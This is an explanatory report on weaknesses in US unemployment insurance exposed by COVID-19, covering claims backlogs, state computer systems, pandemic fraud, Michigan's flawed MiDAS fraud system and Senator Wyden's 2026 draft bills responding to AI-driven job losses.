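# Weaknesses in US unemployment insurance exposed by COVID-19 and Senator Wyden's 2026 plan for AI job losses

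## How unemployment insurance works and what Wyden proposed in October 2026

Unemployment insurance (UI) is a joint federal-state programme that pays weekly cash benefits to US workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. Congress created it in the Social Security Act of 1935, during the Great Depression. It is meant to replace part of a worker's wages for a limited time and to steady the economy in a recession, since recipients keep buying food and paying rent.

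The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) counts 53 unemployment insurance programmes in the United States, one in each state plus the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Federal law sets broad rules, such as the categories of jobs that a state must cover and the terms on which it can borrow from the federal government when it runs out of benefit money. The U.S. Department of Labor supervises the states and pays their administrative costs. States decide almost everything that a claimant would notice, including how much past work a person needs to qualify, how large the weekly payment is and how long it lasts. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. In July 2025 the maximum weekly benefit was $235 in Mississippi and $1,051 in Massachusetts.

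Each state taxes its employers to pay for regular benefits and keeps the money in its own trust fund account at the U.S. Treasury. An employer generally pays a higher tax rate, up to a maximum, when its former employees draw more in benefits. Employers therefore have a financial interest in whether a former employee's claim succeeds.

This division of labour matters most in a crisis. When Congress adds temporary federal benefits, the states pay them out through the same offices and computers that handle ordinary claims. Money that Congress approves in a week can take much longer to reach people if a state agency cannot process the applications.

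### From layoff to first payment

Suppose a warehouse lays off a clerk in mid-November 2026. The clerk files a claim with the state's unemployment insurance agency, usually online, and gives proof of identity, a list of recent employers and the reason the job ended.

The agency first looks up the clerk's wages, which employers report to the state every quarter. It adds up the wages from the base period, the calendar quarters used to decide whether a claimant qualifies and for how much. Under the traditional rule, the base period is the first four of the last five completed quarters. For a November claim, that means July 2025 to June 2026, so the clerk's most recent months of work do not count. If the total meets the state's minimum, the agency calculates a weekly benefit and notifies the clerk of the amount.

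The agency also has to establish why the job ended. It contacts the employer, who can confirm or dispute the clerk's account. A layoff for lack of work seldom causes trouble. If the employer reports a resignation or misconduct, an agency employee has to collect statements from both sides and make a decision, which the losing side can appeal.

Meanwhile, the clerk certifies to the agency every week or two that he or she is able to work, available for work and looking for it, and reports any earnings. Many states pay nothing for the first week of unemployment, called the "waiting week". After that, benefits go to a bank account or a prepaid debit card. If there is no dispute or backlog, the first payment generally arrives two or three weeks after the clerk files.

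The procedure relies on wages reported by an employer. A freelance designer or a driver for a ride-hailing app usually has no such record, so the claim fails at the first check. According to the Congressional Research Service, self-employed workers, potentially including independent contractors and gig workers, are the largest group that regular UI generally does not cover.

### How Congress gets states to comply

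Congress enforces its standards for state-run UI programmes through a tax on employers. The Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA) sets a rate of 6% on the first $7,000 of each employee's annual pay, or $420 a worker. If a state's UI law meets the federal rules, employers there can get a credit of 5.4 percentage points, called the FUTA credit, which lowers the tax to 0.6%, or $42 a worker.

A state whose law broke the rules would put that credit at risk. Few legislatures would choose this over amending the law, because losing the full credit would cost employers another $378 per worker per year. In a state with five million covered workers, that would total about $1.9 billion a year, and employers would still owe their state unemployment tax.

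The rules are a numbered list in section 3304(a) of the Internal Revenue Code, and Wyden's 2026 proposal would mostly add to that list. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), adds a paragraph requiring at least 26 weeks of benefits and others covering the size of the weekly payment and the state's maximum, among other things. States would have until 1 January 2028 to bring their laws into line with these standards.

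The credit gives states a strong incentive to pass compliant laws, but it does little to make their agencies answer the phone or pay on time. A state with a fully compliant statute can still take months to pay benefits. The Department of Labor influences performance mainly through the administrative money it gives states. Two matching Republican bills from March 2026, H.R. 7847 and S. 4016, would let the department withhold 5% of that money under certain circumstances. The drawback is that this penalty would take money from an agency that may already be short of it.

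### What Congress added in 2020

The CARES Act of 27 March 2020 added three temporary federal programmes to regular UI. The largest added a flat $600 a week to benefits until late July 2020, and Congress revived it at $300 a week from the end of December. The second gave more weeks of benefits to people who had used up their entitlement. The third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), paid people outside regular UI, such as the self-employed, who could not work for a reason connected with COVID-19. After the $600 supplement ended, President Trump used disaster relief money to fund a smaller one covering six weeks, and in December Congress created a minor fourth benefit for people who had both wages and self-employment income. Congress's programmes all expired on 4 September 2021. They had paid out about $661 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, two thirds of it through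 the flat weekly supplement. None of them changed the permanent system, so workers who lost their jobs the week after the programmes expired were covered only by the state rules.

### The package of 23 October 2026

Ron Wyden of Oregon is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which is responsible for unemployment insurance. On 23 October 2026 he released two draft bills, one on benefits and one on taxes. In the committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), he called the existing protection for people who lose their jobs "brittle and out of date" and said that Congress should update it before the next economic crisis.

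The benefits bill is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Its co-sponsors are Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer of New York, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. No Republican has co-sponsored it. The announcement lists three endorsers: the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for low-paid and unemployed workers; the Economic Security Project, which promotes cash support; and Employ America, a research group that argues for full employment.

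The draft has five titles:

- Title I sets federal minimum standards for regular state benefits, including 26 weeks of payments and a weekly benefit of 75% of earlier wages, up to the state's maximum.
- Title II makes the federal government pay the whole cost of Extended Benefits (EB), the permanent programme that adds weeks of benefits when unemployment in a state is high, and rewrites the triggers, the statistical thresholds that switch those weeks on.
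- Title III creates Transition Wages, a federal programme of income support for displaced workers while they retrain, along with a pilot programme of scholarships.
- Title IV creates a Jobseeker Allowance, a federal weekly payment for jobseekers whom regular UI does not cover or pays very little.
- Title V changes how unemployment benefits count towards the earned income tax credit, a federal tax credit for people with low earnings.

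The companion bill would put an excise tax on companies that operate data centers, the large computer sites that run AI systems, and would end several of their federal tax breaks. Wyden had argued for it in a white paper published in August on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) site. He presents the tax as a way to pay for help to workers, but he released the bill as a separate draft, so Congress could pass either the benefits or the tax alone.

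### Which parts are new

Most of the benefits bill predates the current worry about AI. Wyden and Bennet published the first version as a discussion draft in April 2021, while the pandemic programmes were still paying benefits. *Wyden, Bennet Unveil Unemployment Insurance Overhaul* (Senate Finance Committee, 2021) gave four aims: raise basic benefits, narrow the differences between states, create a permanent benefit for the self-employed, and tie extra weeks to economic conditions. The draft already included the standards of 26 weeks and 75% of wages, as well as a Jobseeker Allowance of $250 a week. Wyden traced the problems to before COVID-19, saying that the system had been broken for decades and that neglect made it harder to run in an emergency.

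In October 2023 the two senators introduced the plan as a bill, with Representative Don Beyer of Virginia sponsoring it in the House. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) includes a statement from Michele Evermore of the Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, pointing out that bipartisan commissions had recommended such reforms as far back as 1980 and 1996. Wyden and Beyer reintroduced the bill on 16 July 2025. The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), went to the Finance Committee as S. 2312. Its six co-sponsors were five Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them. The Jobseeker Allowance was still $250 a week, although consumer prices had risen by about a fifth since the first draft.

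The 2026 draft follows the 2025 bill closely. Its contents page has 33 numbered sections after the short title, and 29 of them have a counterpart in the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). All eighteen sections on regular benefits reappear in the same order. Four sections are new:

- Transition Wages (section 301)
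- the scholarship pilot (section 302)
- a section on suitable work (section 119)
- the change to the earned income tax credit (section 501)

The inherited sections would largely make permanent the fixes that Congress passed as emergency legislation in 2020. The Jobseeker Allowance would permanently cover the self-employed, whom PUA covered for about eighteen months. Title II would make permanent the full federal funding of Extended Benefits that Congress provided during the pandemic. Another inherited section would raise benefits to 100% of earlier wages, up to the state's maximum, during a public health emergency or major disaster. These provisions would also help people who lose jobs to AI, except for the last one, which a wave of layoffs would not obviously trigger.

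Transition Wages and the scholarships address the needs of workers whose old jobs may not come back. Many people who lost work in the spring of 2020 needed benefits to support them until a restaurant or hotel reopened. A translator or call center worker whose employer has switched to software may have no job to return to. In an interview for Blake's (2026) Newsweek article, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, personal finance writer Michael Ryan praised the bill for this reason, saying that finding another job and rebuilding a career are separate problems.

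The suitable-work section could matter to the same people. In UI law, "suitable work" means a job that a claimant cannot turn down without risking the benefit. When an occupation is shrinking, many of the remaining offers will be for lower pay or in another line of work, and the definition determines how soon a claimant must accept one. The tax-credit change is less tied to AI. The credit depends on earnings, and unemployment benefits do not count as earnings under current law. This affects low-paid workers whatever the cause of the layoff.

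The 2021 discussion draft set out principles for financing the system, including a higher FUTA wage base than the present $7,000 and minimum solvency levels for state trust funds. Neither the 2025 summary nor the 2026 contents page has a section on financing. The 2026 draft also has no section devoted to claims processing or fraud. Wyden and Bennet had put administration and technology into separate legislation before 2021, where both have stayed.

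### Prospects

The text Wyden released leaves the bill number and committee name blank. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described the bill as one of a series of recent bills on AI and jobs, many of which focus on training. Some coverage described Wyden as "introducing" the act, but on 26 October Blake still classed both proposals as draft legislation and considered the benefits bill unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

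The plan also has little time to pass. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Wyden would then have to start again in the Congress elected in November 2026. A more supportive committee might not be enough, because most legislation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate and President Trump, who is in office until January 2029, could veto it. Earlier versions of the overhaul did not pass while Wyden chaired the Finance Committee from 2021 until the start of 2025, even though Democrats also held the House and the White House for the first two of those years.

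Republicans' interest in unemployment insurance has mostly been in recovering money. In March 2025 the House voted 295 to 127 for a bill that would extend the time limit for prosecuting pandemic benefit fraud from five years to ten. It passed another bill with the same extension by voice vote in June 2026. But in July 2024 Wyden and Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who now chairs the Finance Committee, proposed a bipartisan bill to prevent fraud and make benefits easier to access. *Crapo, Wyden Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance*, from Senator Crapo's office, lists five other Republicans and five other Democrats as co-sponsors. The bill dealt with administration and did not change how generous benefits are.

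The parties are much further apart on who should get benefits and on what terms. Wyden's 2025 bill would have stopped states from denying benefits in certain labour disputes, and the 2026 draft keeps a section on the subject. On the day Wyden introduced the 2025 bill, Representative Rudy Yakym, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to bar anyone who takes part in a strike or supports it financially from receiving benefits. Another Republican bill, H.R. 1119, would require claimants to comply with reasonable requests from prospective employers, including requests for a drug test.

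Business criticism has so far focused on the tax. *Roundtable Weekly*, the newsletter of the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby, called the August plan a set of "discriminatory tax penalties" that would deny data centers rules open to other kinds of investment. Employers in general would also have a reason to resist the benefits bill, because higher minimum standards raise what states pay out, and state payroll taxes on employers fund those payments. The federal money in the draft goes to other things, such as Extended Benefits and the Jobseeker Allowance.

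Democrats have not settled on Wyden's approach. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic plans on AI when the data center tax appeared in August. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, nearly 80% of Americans said that protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important, though this does not show that they support Wyden's bill.

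### The claim that little has changed

Wyden's argument depends on the factual claim that the weaknesses of 2020 are still there. Beyer said in the Senate Finance Committee's 2023 announcement that, without permanent reform, the country was "just as unprepared for a major crisis as we were before the pandemic". NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) treats the pandemic as both a recent test of whether UI can respond to mass job loss and a warning against waiting until the next crisis has begun. Both statements come from sponsors and supporters of the legislation, and Beyer's is three years old.

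The claim is largely accurate for federal law. By July 2026, the current Congress had enacted one law with UI provisions, which stops federally funded benefits for people who earned $1 million or more in their base period. The Congressional Budget Office expected this change to reduce spending by less than $500,000 over about ten years. A 2024 law widened access to the interviews at which state staff check claimants' eligibility and help them look for work. Neither law changed benefit amounts, the treatment of the self-employed or the triggers for extra weeks of benefits.

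However, states can fix much of the system without waiting for Congress, and they now owe the federal government less. At the end of September 2020, 19 jurisdictions owed a combined $34.1 billion that they had borrowed to keep paying benefits. By the end of June 2026, only California was still in debt, owing $18.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. States that repaid their loans have not necessarily built reserves, but calling them "just as unprepared" is too sweeping.

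## Processing claims: computers, staff and delays

In early 2020, a little over 200,000 people a week filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the United States. According to the Labor Department, more than six million filed in a single week at the start of April. The previous record, set in October 1982, was 695,000. State agencies faced this surge with roughly the same staff and software they had in February, when unemployment was near a fifty-year low.

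Many states could not keep up with claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2022 that millions of workers had faced delays in getting benefits. GAO later testified that some of the long waits had caused financial hardship. Under federal rules, a state is expected to make 87% of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first week for which it owes a benefit, or within 21 days if it has no waiting week. In 2020 the national share fell far below 87%.

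### Where claims got stuck

If the warehouse clerk had been laid off at the end of March 2020, he or she might have had trouble filing at all. State websites crashed or timed out, and people who gave up on them phoned instead. Wisconsin's Legislative Audit Bureau counted 41.1 million calls to the state's unemployment call centers between mid-March and the end of June, of which staff answered about 0.5%. Many were repeat calls, so the share of claimants who eventually got through was higher. Florida's website failed so often that in April the state began handing out paper forms, which someone then had to enter into the system.

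The next step was the wage match, which is mostly automatic, so a claimant with one employer and a complete record would probably have passed quickly. A missing quarter, a misspelled name or wages from another state would have sent the claim to an agency employee. Even after Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) began, many states required self-employed people to apply for regular benefits and be denied before applying for PUA, so one person could file two claims.

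The agency then had to give the employer a chance to respond, normally by sending a notice and allowing a week or two for a reply. In April 2020 that notice could arrive at a closed building while the personnel manager was at home. A missing reply does not usually defeat a claim, but the agency may have to wait for the deadline before it can act.

Disputed claims took longest because an employee has to decide each one. If an agency can decide 1,000 disputes a week but receives 10,000 a week for eight weeks, it ends the surge with 72,000 undecided cases. Even if new disputes then drop back to 1,000 a week and the agency doubles its capacity, it needs another 72 weeks to clear the backlog. This is why some people were still waiting for a decision long after the number of new claims had fallen.

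In September 2020, a team appointed by California Governor Gavin Newsom found about 1.6 million claims waiting for action, including nearly 600,000 new claims more than three weeks old. The state stopped taking new claims for two weeks while it installed a new identity check and worked on the backlog.

Payments could stop even after a claim was approved. A claimant who truthfully certified that a stay-at-home order prevented them from looking for work could lose benefits until the agency changed the question or an employee reviewed the case. Appeals follow denials by weeks or months, so the appeals backlog grew later and lasted longer than the backlog of claims.

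### Old software

GAO examined the computer systems of eight states in a 2023 study. In February of that year, six of the states were still replacing systems that were between 7 and about 50 years old. The other two had finished replacing theirs in 2018 and 2021. GAO picked the eight for variety in location and size, so the proportions do not represent the whole country.

The oldest systems run on mainframes (large central computers) with programs written in COBOL, a language that dates from 1959. A mainframe can process many routine claims, often in overnight batches. Changing a benefit rule is harder because the rule may appear in many parts of the code and few programmers now learn COBOL. In April 2020 New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew the language.

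The age of a computer system explains only part of the trouble, and its design matters too. Florida's system broke down even though it dated only from 2013, and at least one state in GAO's sample was replacing software that was only about seven years old. States that had moved to cloud computing, which lets an agency rent more capacity when demand rises, told GAO that their systems had become more stable.

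Agencies also tend to lack the staff needed to replace a system. Most of the eight states told GAO that they had too few staff for the work, or too few with the right expertise, and all eight relied heavily on contractors. The employees who best understand the old rules are often the ones processing claims, so lending them to the new project slows current payments.

### Staff numbers that follow past workload

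The federal unemployment tax pays for most of the staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal law reserves a state's own unemployment tax for benefits. The Labor Department sets each state's basic grant according to the workload it expects, using past claims as a guide, and pays more when claims exceed that level.

This saves money in good years, but it leaves the grant, and usually the staff, smallest at the end of a long expansion, just before a recession. States entered 2020 in that position. A state can add to the federal grant from its general budget, but it has little reason to pay for idle claims examiners when unemployment is low.

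States got extra administrative money early in the pandemic, through emergency grants authorised by a law of 18 March 2020, nine days before the CARES Act, but they could not add trained staff as quickly. A new recruit can answer simple calls within days but needs months to learn how to decide a dispute about misconduct, and experienced staff have to do the teaching. Newsom's team found that California's hiring drive was taking its best claims processors off claims to train recruits. The Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025), a plan for transforming the system, also attributes the severe backlogs to the surge in claims combined with shortages of experienced staff and computer problems.

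### New programmes in a few weeks

The CARES Act required the same agencies to build new benefits during the surge. PUA needed its own application form and list of acceptable reasons for being out of work. It also needed a way to check self-employment income, information states had never collected for this purpose. States had trouble adapting their systems to the new rules for gig workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GAO tags unemployment insurance as 'high risk'* (2022). The Labor Department's inspector general later found that states took more than five weeks on average to make their first PUA payments.

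Congress chose a flat $600 supplement partly because many states' software could not calculate a percentage of each worker's wage quickly enough. States still had to change their systems each time the supplement started, stopped or changed size.

The three causes made one another worse, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Modern software would not have fixed the shortage of examiners, and states would have had to build PUA however many examiners they had. But the surge and the new programmes ended in 2021, so any delays since then must have other causes.

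### How much has improved

In early 2025, when unemployment was low, payments were still slower than before the pandemic. GAO's *Heightened Attention Could Save Billions More and Improve Government Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2025) lists a return to pre-pandemic payment times among the benefits that further reform could bring. States added extra identity checks in response to fraud, and these probably account for some of the delay.

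GAO put unemployment insurance on its High-Risk List in June 2022, outside the list's normal two-year cycle. The listing has no legal force, but GAO rates each listed programme against five criteria and uses the ratings to press for changes. In its first ratings, in February 2025, GAO judged that the Labor Department had met the criteria for leadership commitment and an action plan, and had partly met those for capacity, monitoring and demonstrated progress.

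The action plan in *Building Resilience*, which the department first published in April 2024, contained 53 actions for the department and the states. By December 2024, officials counted 20 as finished and 27 as under way, including all five actions on state computer systems. Another 21 proposed changes in law had not passed. Two of them concerned administrative funding, which the department cannot increase on its own.

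GAO based these ratings on the situation in January 2025, so they reflect little of what the Trump administration has done since. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling on 16 June 2026, reported that the system was still on the High-Risk List. The department had not completed everything in the plan and had yet to show that it had measured how well states' computer systems perform.

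In December 2024, the Department of Labor published standards that include measures such as how long claimants take to complete a task online and how many processing errors occur. According to GAO, the department encourages states to use the standards but does not require it. Without comparable results, the federal government has little basis for judging which states could withstand another surge in claims.

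### The modernization money

The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 gave the Labor Department $2 billion to prevent fraud, widen access to benefits and help states pay on time. The department was slow to commit the money. In June 2023, the Fiscal Responsibility Act cancelled part of the uncommitted funds, leaving $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Much of the cut seems to have come from computer projects. In May 2023 the Department of Labor had offered up to $653 million for technology, mostly as grants to states. By September it had provided $204.2 million, according to GAO. Separate grants worth $219 million paid for fairer access to benefits in 45 states and the District of Columbia.

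On 22 May 2025 the Labor Department notified Congress that it was ending the grants because they no longer matched its priorities. By then it had awarded over $780 million, and states had completed more than 225 projects, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025). One project simplified New Jersey's application, which had not been updated in over a decade. Michele Evermore, who helped run the modernization office under President Biden, estimated that the decision affected up to $400 million in unspent money. The department confirmed a cut of roughly that size to the Washington Examiner (*Labor Department cuts $400 million from unemployment benefits system 'riddled with waste'*, 2025).

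On those figures, states got to spend about $380 million, less than a fifth of what Congress approved in 2021.

The department argued that the Biden administration had wasted the opportunity on bureaucracy and equitable access projects, citing equity analyses and an Office of the Unemployed Workers' Advocate. *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements in Access* (2025), from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, offers some support for this view. The auditors concluded that the department's employment branch had not made sure that the $219 million in access grants showed results. The lack of measured results made the projects hard to defend, though it does not prove that they failed.

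The argument is much weaker for the computer grants. Andrew Stettner, who ran the modernization office until December 2024, pointed out that states had also used the money to verify identities and catch fraud, which the Trump administration says it wants. He told Axios that when he left, states had spent about $100 million of the access money but only $2 million of the $204 million for technology, because they were still planning and choosing contractors (reported in Newsmax, 2025). The cancellation therefore threatened far more of the technology money than of the access money, even though the department's complaints were about access.

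Stettner's figures also show that states had spent only about 1% of the technology grants more than three years after the American Rescue Plan. Inspector General Anthony D'Esposito has since announced an audit of how states used the $204 million. In Federal News Network's *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*, he complains that too many states still blame outdated computers despite having accepted the money. Unless spending sped up sharply in early 2025, his auditors may find that the department withdrew most of the money before states had spent it on computer systems.

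The effects varied widely between states. Oregon lost four grants, but one of them, a $3 million award that paid community organisations to help people apply, had only about three weeks left to run, according to MyBasin's *U.S. Department of Labor Terminates Four Federal Unemployment Insurance Grants in Oregon* (2025). The state had already moved its unemployment claims to a new system in March 2024.

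Wisconsin was in the middle of replacing its system, which a state law from early 2021 requires. Four years later, *2021 Wisconsin Act 4 Quarterly Report* (Blumenfeld and Pechacek, 2025) still covered the software that processes and pays claims. Governor Tony Evers wants the federal government to restore about $29 million. His 30 April letter to Sonderling (Evers, 2026) was his administration's fourth request, according to *Gov. Evers AGAIN Urges Trump Administration to Restore Funding* (Office of Governor Tony Evers, 2026).

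The Labor Department said in 2025 that it might offer new grants after reviewing the programme. The pandemic fraud bill that the House passed in March 2025 would make further cuts by taking back some administrative funding, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What Wyden's proposals would do to the workload

The 2026 Senate draft has no section on technology or staffing, but it would change the work of every state agency. For example, the new base period rule in Section 105 would make states count wages from the most recently completed quarter, at least for people who would otherwise fail to qualify. If someone filed in early October, that quarter would have ended only days earlier, and employers generally do not have to report those wages until the end of the month. The agency would therefore need payslips or a call to the employer. Many states already have a similar rule,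 so the extra work would fall mainly on the others.

The same section would let some people use at least four additional quarters if illness, unpaid leave or caring for a relative had reduced their earnings. Staff may have to check the reason. The Jobseeker Allowance would bring in still more claimants without a standard wage record.

States would need the same programmers and managers for all of this work as for replacing their systems. If Congress passed the draft early in 2027, states would have less than a year to change their laws and software before the standards took effect on 1 January 2028. By comparison, Wisconsin has been working on its new system for more than five years.

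Permanent rules could prevent a repeat of the rush in 2020. If the Jobseeker Allowance already existed, states would not have to create a programme for the self-employed during a recession. The draft would also raise benefits to 100% of earlier wages in an emergency, which requires an individual calculation of the kind that many states could not add in time in 2020. The draft would give states a few years' notice, so they could build and test the calculation before anyone needed it, but it includes no dedicated funding for the work.

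Wyden's 2024 bill with Mike Crapo, the *Unemployment Insurance Integrity and Accessibility Act*, would have addressed the claims process more directly. By the end of 2027, each state would have needed an online system that works on phones and tablets, uses plain language and accepts supporting documents electronically. The system would have had to be accessible to people with disabilities, people who struggle to read and people who speak other languages. States would also have had to let people file in person if they could not use the website, and offer several ways to get help.

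Another section would require employers and agencies to be able to exchange information about claims electronically. That could shorten the wait for an employer's answer, especially when nobody is in the office to open mail. In the National Employment Law Project's *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*, the group's president, Rebecca Dixon, welcomed the access and technology rules but had concerns about other parts of the plan.

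These rules would fix several of the obstacles the clerk would have met in April 2020, but they would do less about the volume of claims. A website that is readable on a phone can still crash when twenty times the usual number of people log in. The bill's summary includes no test of capacity under heavy load and no change to the formula that ties staffing to past claims.

The bill offered states a new source of money by letting them keep up to 5% of the overpayments they recovered and up to 25% of recovered fraudulent payments from the federal pandemic programmes. They could spend it on technology or faster payment, among other uses. The money from pandemic fraud would dwindle as old cases closed. The 5% share would also be a poor way to pay for a surge in claims, because the extra claims arrive at once and recoveries can take years.

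## Fraud, overpayments and wrongful denials

During the pandemic, state agencies paid tens of billions of dollars to thieves while withholding benefits from people entitled to them. Fixing one problem often worsened the other, because each new identity check stopped some thieves but also delayed some genuine claimants.

### Improper payments, overpayments and fraud

An improper payment is one that a state should not have made, or one that was too large or too small. An overpayment is money that a claimant received but was not entitled to. It counts as fraud only if someone deliberately deceived the agency.

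The improper-payment total includes honest mistakes and agency errors as well as fraud, so calling the whole total "fraud" in a headline exaggerates the theft. Suppose the warehouse clerk finds a new job and reports the first wages in the week they arrive, but the state requires claimants to report wages in the week they earn them. The state may then overpay the clerk because of an honest mistake. The agency can also cause an overpayment by miscalculating the weekly amount. If a stranger claims benefits in the clerk's name, the whole sum is fraud.

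The official improper-payment rate also excludes wrongful denials. It is based on a random sample of paid claims that state investigators re-examine. They check a separate sample of denials, but those results do not count toward the rate. A state could therefore improve its rate by turning away every doubtful applicant, even though some eligible people would go without benefits.

### Why Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was easy to defraud

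In regular UI, employers help catch identity theft. If a thief files in the name of someone who is still at work, the employer gets a notice and can reply that the person never left. With PUA, there was often no employer to notify. For most of 2020, applicants certified their own eligibility and could collect a minimum payment without proving past income, so a stolen name, birth date and Social Security number could be enough to get benefits.

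Backdating made each theft more profitable. A thief who applied in California at the end of June 2020 could claim 21 weeks of benefits, backdated to early February. At the state's minimum PUA rate of $167 a week, plus the $600 weekly federal supplement for the 13 weeks since late March, the claim was worth about $11,300.

In December 2020, about eight months into PUA, Congress began requiring proof of past work for the program and stopped new applicants from claiming benefits for weeks before that month.

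The Department of Labor's *Pandemic Overpayments Established and Recovered by State* gives a rough measure of how much difference employer records made. By 26 April 2026, states had formally identified overpayments equal to 19% of all PUA benefits, compared with 4% of benefits under the federal programme that gave extra weeks to people who had already qualified for regular UI. Both figures include overpayments caused by honest mistakes and depend on how hard each state looked for them.

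### How much was stolen

GAO estimated in September 2023 that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the unemployment benefits paid under all state and federal programmes from April 2020 to May 2023. GAO's analysts checked a sample of payments for warning signs, such as a recipient listed as dead or several signs of fraud on one claim, and extrapolated to the rest, according to The Washington Times (2023). These signs do not prove fraud, and the Labor Department said that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", as Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reported.

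The department's inspector general had given a larger figure than GAO's in February 2023, at least $191 billion. *Watchdog agency increases its pandemic unemployment benefits fraud estimate* (Mizelle and Luhby) compares the two. The inspector general's figure covers improper payments of every kind and was calculated by multiplying about $888 billion in benefits by an improper-payment rate of 21.5%. That rate did not include PUA, for which the department later reported a rate of 35.9%. The inspector general attributed over $76 billion of the total to fraud, according to RealClearPolicy (2023).

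Older, much smaller figures still circulate. The Labor Department reported about $2.2 billion in likely fraud in 2022, but GAO pointed out that this figure excluded all four emergency programmes. GAO reached its own first estimate, over $60 billion, by applying the low end of the 2021 fraud rate for regular UI to the pandemic programmes as well, and it advised caution about that method.

By late April 2026, states had identified $62.6 billion in overpayments across the three main federal programmes and recovered $5.5 billion, or about 9%. At a hearing in March 2026, Representative Darin LaHood cited Labor Department data showing that states had recovered only 5% of fraudulent payments, according to The Washington Times (2026).

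Even that 5% looks better than it is, because it seems to count only the fraud states have identified. By May 2023 states had confirmed $5.3 billion in fraud and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of what GAO estimates thieves took. Some of the rest may still be in bank accounts. A witness at the March hearing said banks had tried to return suspicious money but could not find anyone to take it, and that they feared liability if they froze an account. The fraud bill the House passed in June 2026 would set up a task force to trace unspent benefits on prepaid cards.

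### Eligible people locked out or billed

At the end of 2020, California froze about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had marked as suspicious. Around 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. During a winter surge of COVID-19, those claimants had to prove who they were before their payments resumed.

Many states hired a private company, ID.me, to check identities. Claimants photographed an identity document and took a selfie, and software compared the two. Anyone who failed had to wait for a video call. The process was hardest for people who lacked a good smartphone or whose names differed between records. If a thief had already filed a claim in someone's name, the state could mistake the real person for the thief.

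States paid other claimants and later demanded money back. For example, PUA based a self-employed person's payments on net income, after business expenses, but some applicants entered their gross receipts. States that checked the figures months later demanded repayment of the excess, which many people had already spent on rent and food.

A state can cancel such a debt by granting a waiver, usually if the claimant was not at fault and repayment would be "contrary to equity and good conscience", which broadly means unfair in the circumstances. The CARES Act did not allow waivers for PUA until Congress added them in December 2020. In February 2022, the Labor Department let states waive several common types of overpayment without an application from each person. States could still decline to offer waivers, so people who had made the same mistake could owe thousands of dollars in one state and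 nothing in another.

Lawmakers disagree about how to treat these cases. When the House passed a pandemic fraud bill by 230 votes to 200 in May 2023, the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, objected that the bill would penalise recipients for unintentional errors.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan made the same kind of mistake before the pandemic. In October 2013, its unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' wage reports and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case.

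One flaw in MiDAS was that it sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks, even though benefits depend on what a person earned each week. For example, a worker might earn $13,000 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, lose the job and draw $350 a week in benefits for the other six. MiDAS would assign $1,000 in wages to every week and flag the worker for hiding wages while on benefits.

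MiDAS then sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account the worker had stopped using after finding a new job. If the worker didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The worker in this example would owe the $2,100 in benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,500 before interest. The state collected such debts from wages and tax refunds.

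The agency first reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% were wrong. A fuller review of about 40,000 such cases found an error rate of 85%. An employee had played some part in about 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud had still been overpaid because of honest mistakes.

Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. The money came too late to keep some claimants out of bankruptcy.

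The 44% figure is a warning for any state that plans to add a human reviewer to an automated system. A reviewer who sees only the computer's conclusion, or has only a few minutes for each case, may simply approve the computer's decision.

### Paying fast or checking first

In 2020 states "prioritized benefit payments over prevention, detection, and recovery activities", according to an inspector general's audit quoted in The Washington Times (2025). This was understandable while millions of households had no income, but the low recovery rates show how hard it was to get improper payments back.

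Checking every claim before paying it delays money to genuine claimants. Suppose a state receives a million claims, of which 100,000 are fraudulent, and its software flags 95% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the genuine ones. It catches 95,000 fraudulent claims but also delays 45,000 genuine ones. If an employee needs half an hour to resolve each flagged claim, clearing the backlog would take about 40 people a year. If only 10,000 of the million claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag about five genuine claims for every fraudulent one.

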